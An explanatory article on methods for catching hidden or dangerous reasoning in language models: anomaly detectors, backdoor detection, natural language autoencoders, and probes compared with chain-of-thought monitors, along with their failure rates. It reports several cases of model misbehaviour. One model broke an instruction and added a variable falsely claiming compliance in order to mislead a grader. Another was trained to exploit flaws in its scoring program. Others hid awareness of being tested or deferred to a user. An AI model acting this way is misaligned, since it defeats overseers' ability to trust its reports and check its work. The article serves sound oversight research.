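Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, built a harder test by fine-tuning models to be "quirky". Each question mentions a character, for example by asking whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The model learns to answer correctly when the character is Alice, but to use a fixed rule of thumb that is right on only some questions when the character is Bob. A detector trains only on Alice's easy questions, and then has to distinguish Alice's hard questions from Bob's.

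EleutherAI trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the model's answer on Alice's easy questions, then looked for unusual combinations of probe outputs. This detector got a mean AUROC of 0.95 on the first version, but any detector could get a perfect score on that version by checking whether the prompt contained the word "Alice".

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Four of the Alice-like names appeared in the trusted examples, and the test used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, using these names made detection worse, or no better, on all but one dataset. The probe-based detector also got significantly worse, which surprised the researchers because a good probe for the answer should not depend on the name.

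They distinguished two settings. In the online setting, the detector has only the trusted examples and must judge each new one as it arrives. In the offline setting, it also has all the test examples, without labels, before it judges any of them.

The best offline method, quantum entropy, first rescales the states so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test examples vary most, on the theory that a second kind of behaviour causes this variation. Each example's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its distance along that direction. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the best online methods averaged 0.852 and 0.762.

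The offline figures would be hard to match in practice, because the test sets contained many Bob examples. Suppose Bob's states are 5 standard deviations from Alice's along some direction. If half the examples are Bob's, they add 0.5 × 0.5 × 5² = 6.25 to a variance of 1, which is easy to detect, but if one example in 100,000 is Bob's, they add only 0.00025. The online figures are a better guide to how well the method would catch a rare event the first time it happens.

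No detector worked on every dataset. On the five arithmetic datasets, the average AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On Llama's five other datasets, it was between 0.42 and 0.53, which is close to chance. Three of those five gave the detectors little to detect, because Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on hard questions. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment datasets, but the averages there were still only 0.49 and 0.53.

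More sophisticated detectors did, at best, about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI tried a sparse autoencoder and a normalising flow, a network that can learn complicated patterns in the trusted states. Performance depended mostly on how far apart the average Alice and Bob states were, relative to their overall spread. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work a lower priority.

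Even the good results leave some doubt about what the detectors found. A detector of unusual reasons should work even when Alice and Bob give the same answer. On Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.926 on such questions, so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. But the model also has to represent which kind of character it is answering for, and a detector might respond only to that representation and not to the rule of thumb.

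*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use hidden states. It estimates how much a little more training on trusted examples would change the model's output on a new input. If the trusted examples have almost no influence on the output, the model probably produced it by a different mechanism. The method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every type of language-model backdoor tested. Training can weaken the signal a detector relies on, but this method still worked on backdoors whose makers had disguised the hidden states.

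### Ten cases in a million

The hypothetical alarm from the start catches 90% of dangerous responses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If only 10 responses in a million involve dangerous hidden reasoning, instead of 100, it produces 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

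The example is optimistic about the detector's accuracy. If scores for normal and dangerous responses followed bell curves of equal width, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.995 to catch 90% of dangerous responses while falsely flagging 1% of normal ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.936 would catch 43% of dangerous responses, and one with an AUROC of 0.791 would catch 12%.

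Such an alarm can still be useful. The 10,000 responses it flags contain nine dangerous ones, while a random sample of the same size would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing any. A second check with the same accuracy and independent errors would reduce the flags to about 8 true and 100 false.

Independent detectors are difficult to build because two that both use hidden states may be misled by the same rare words and sudden changes of topic. Johnston and colleagues found that datasets that were easy for one detector based on activations were nearly always easy for the others, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors based on how activations affect the output agreed less with these, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve performance.

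A flag only shows an overseer where to look, so the second check has to provide some information about what the flagged state contains.

### Reading a flagged state

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to turn a hidden state into ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

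1. The verbaliser receives a hidden state in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original state.

The researchers train the two models together to make the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original. This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so they first train both models on summaries of text. The rebuilt states explain 30% to 40% of the variance after this first stage and 60% to 80% by the end of training.

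The remaining 20% to 40% is a prediction error, the part of the state that the description does not capture. It could be unimportant detail or include the small share of the state that Claude uses for multi-step reasoning.

The descriptions do contain information that the model uses. For the carrot couplet, the NLA description of Claude Opus 4.6's state at the line break mentioned a rabbit, before the model had begun the second line. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, rebuilt the state from the new text and steered the model towards it, about half of the completions changed as intended.

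In a case that matters more to overseers, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any token referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the measure, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved it in the expected direction.

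Real coding sessions served as a check for false positives. Two of the 50 sessions counted as positive, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate among such sessions could plausibly be as high as 14%, so evaluations with rates only just above 5% are weak evidence.

In another test, AI agents had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Anthropic had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The NLA helped agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, but didn't significantly increase the number they found.

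The verbaliser's main weakness is that it makes things up. It often misdescribes the model's input text, for example by naming a historical source that the text never mentions, and this didn't improve with training. Its general themes are more reliable than its details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text, but they have no such check for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

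A verbaliser might also add inferences that the state doesn't contain. It may be unable to put some information into words, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a backdoor's trigger as a possible example. A harmless description therefore doesn't show that a flagged state is harmless. The description can also depend on the layer. In the Haiku audit, descriptions from an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring program, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way up didn't.

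NLAs take too much compute to run on everything, but an alarm could help choose where to run them. Describing every token in a million responses of 1,000 tokens each would take about 500 billion tokens, while describing ten tokens in each of 10,000 flagged responses would take 50 million. The choice of tokens matters. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens usually missed the relevant passage. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's written suspicion showed no sign of it. An obvious experiment would be to describe the 50 tokens with the highest prediction error and see whether they reveal more than random ones.

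### Trained probes and text monitors

An overseer can also have a language model read the chain of thought. In a 2026 forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared such monitors with classifiers trained on labelled examples, using nine tasks they had chosen to be hard for monitors. Most tasks used Qwen3 32B. The monitor, GPT-5.2, received a description of the task, with or without a few examples. The trained classifiers included several kinds of probe on the model's hidden states, and a simple method that uses only the text and weights its words by frequency.

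On six of the nine tasks, the best trained classifier beat the best monitor. The gap was largest in predicting whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers determined the right answer by sampling 50 continuations from the same point. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90, even when they were trained on other kinds of problem. The monitors nearly always predicted that the model was about to stop, and did worse than guessing on unfamiliar material.

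Much of this advantage may come from having training examples rather than from access to hidden states. The word-frequency method, which used only the text, was among the best on average when the test material differed from the training material. Monitors did better than the linear and sparse-autoencoder probes at judging whether a chain of thought was unusually long for its question, which requires knowing what a typical answer looks like. A newer model might also make a better monitor than GPT-5.2.

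One task is close to what overseers care about. A user mentions that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, which is always correct, and the classifier must decide whether the model deferred to the professor or reached the answer itself. The score is the share of positive cases correctly identified multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly identified, and chance is 0.25. On familiar material, the monitors did best, with a score of 0.77. On questions about everyday physics, the monitor without examples fell to 0.46, and the best method was a probe that reads the whole sequence of states, at 0.67.

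These probes need labelled examples of the behaviour, which are hard to get for hidden reasoning that nobody has yet observed. Anomaly detectors need only examples of normal behaviour, but those examples give less information about which departures from normal matter.

Both kinds of detector need a threshold, and thresholds often failed on new material. When Ivanova and colleagues tried to detect when a model was giving in to a user's opinion, a linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas but only about chance on judging sarcasm. Its ranking of the responses worsened less than its score, so much of the loss came from using a threshold chosen for the moral dilemmas. In the example of a million responses, if the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 5% on unfamiliar text, the detector would flag 50,000 responses instead of 10,000, with the same nine or so real cases among them.
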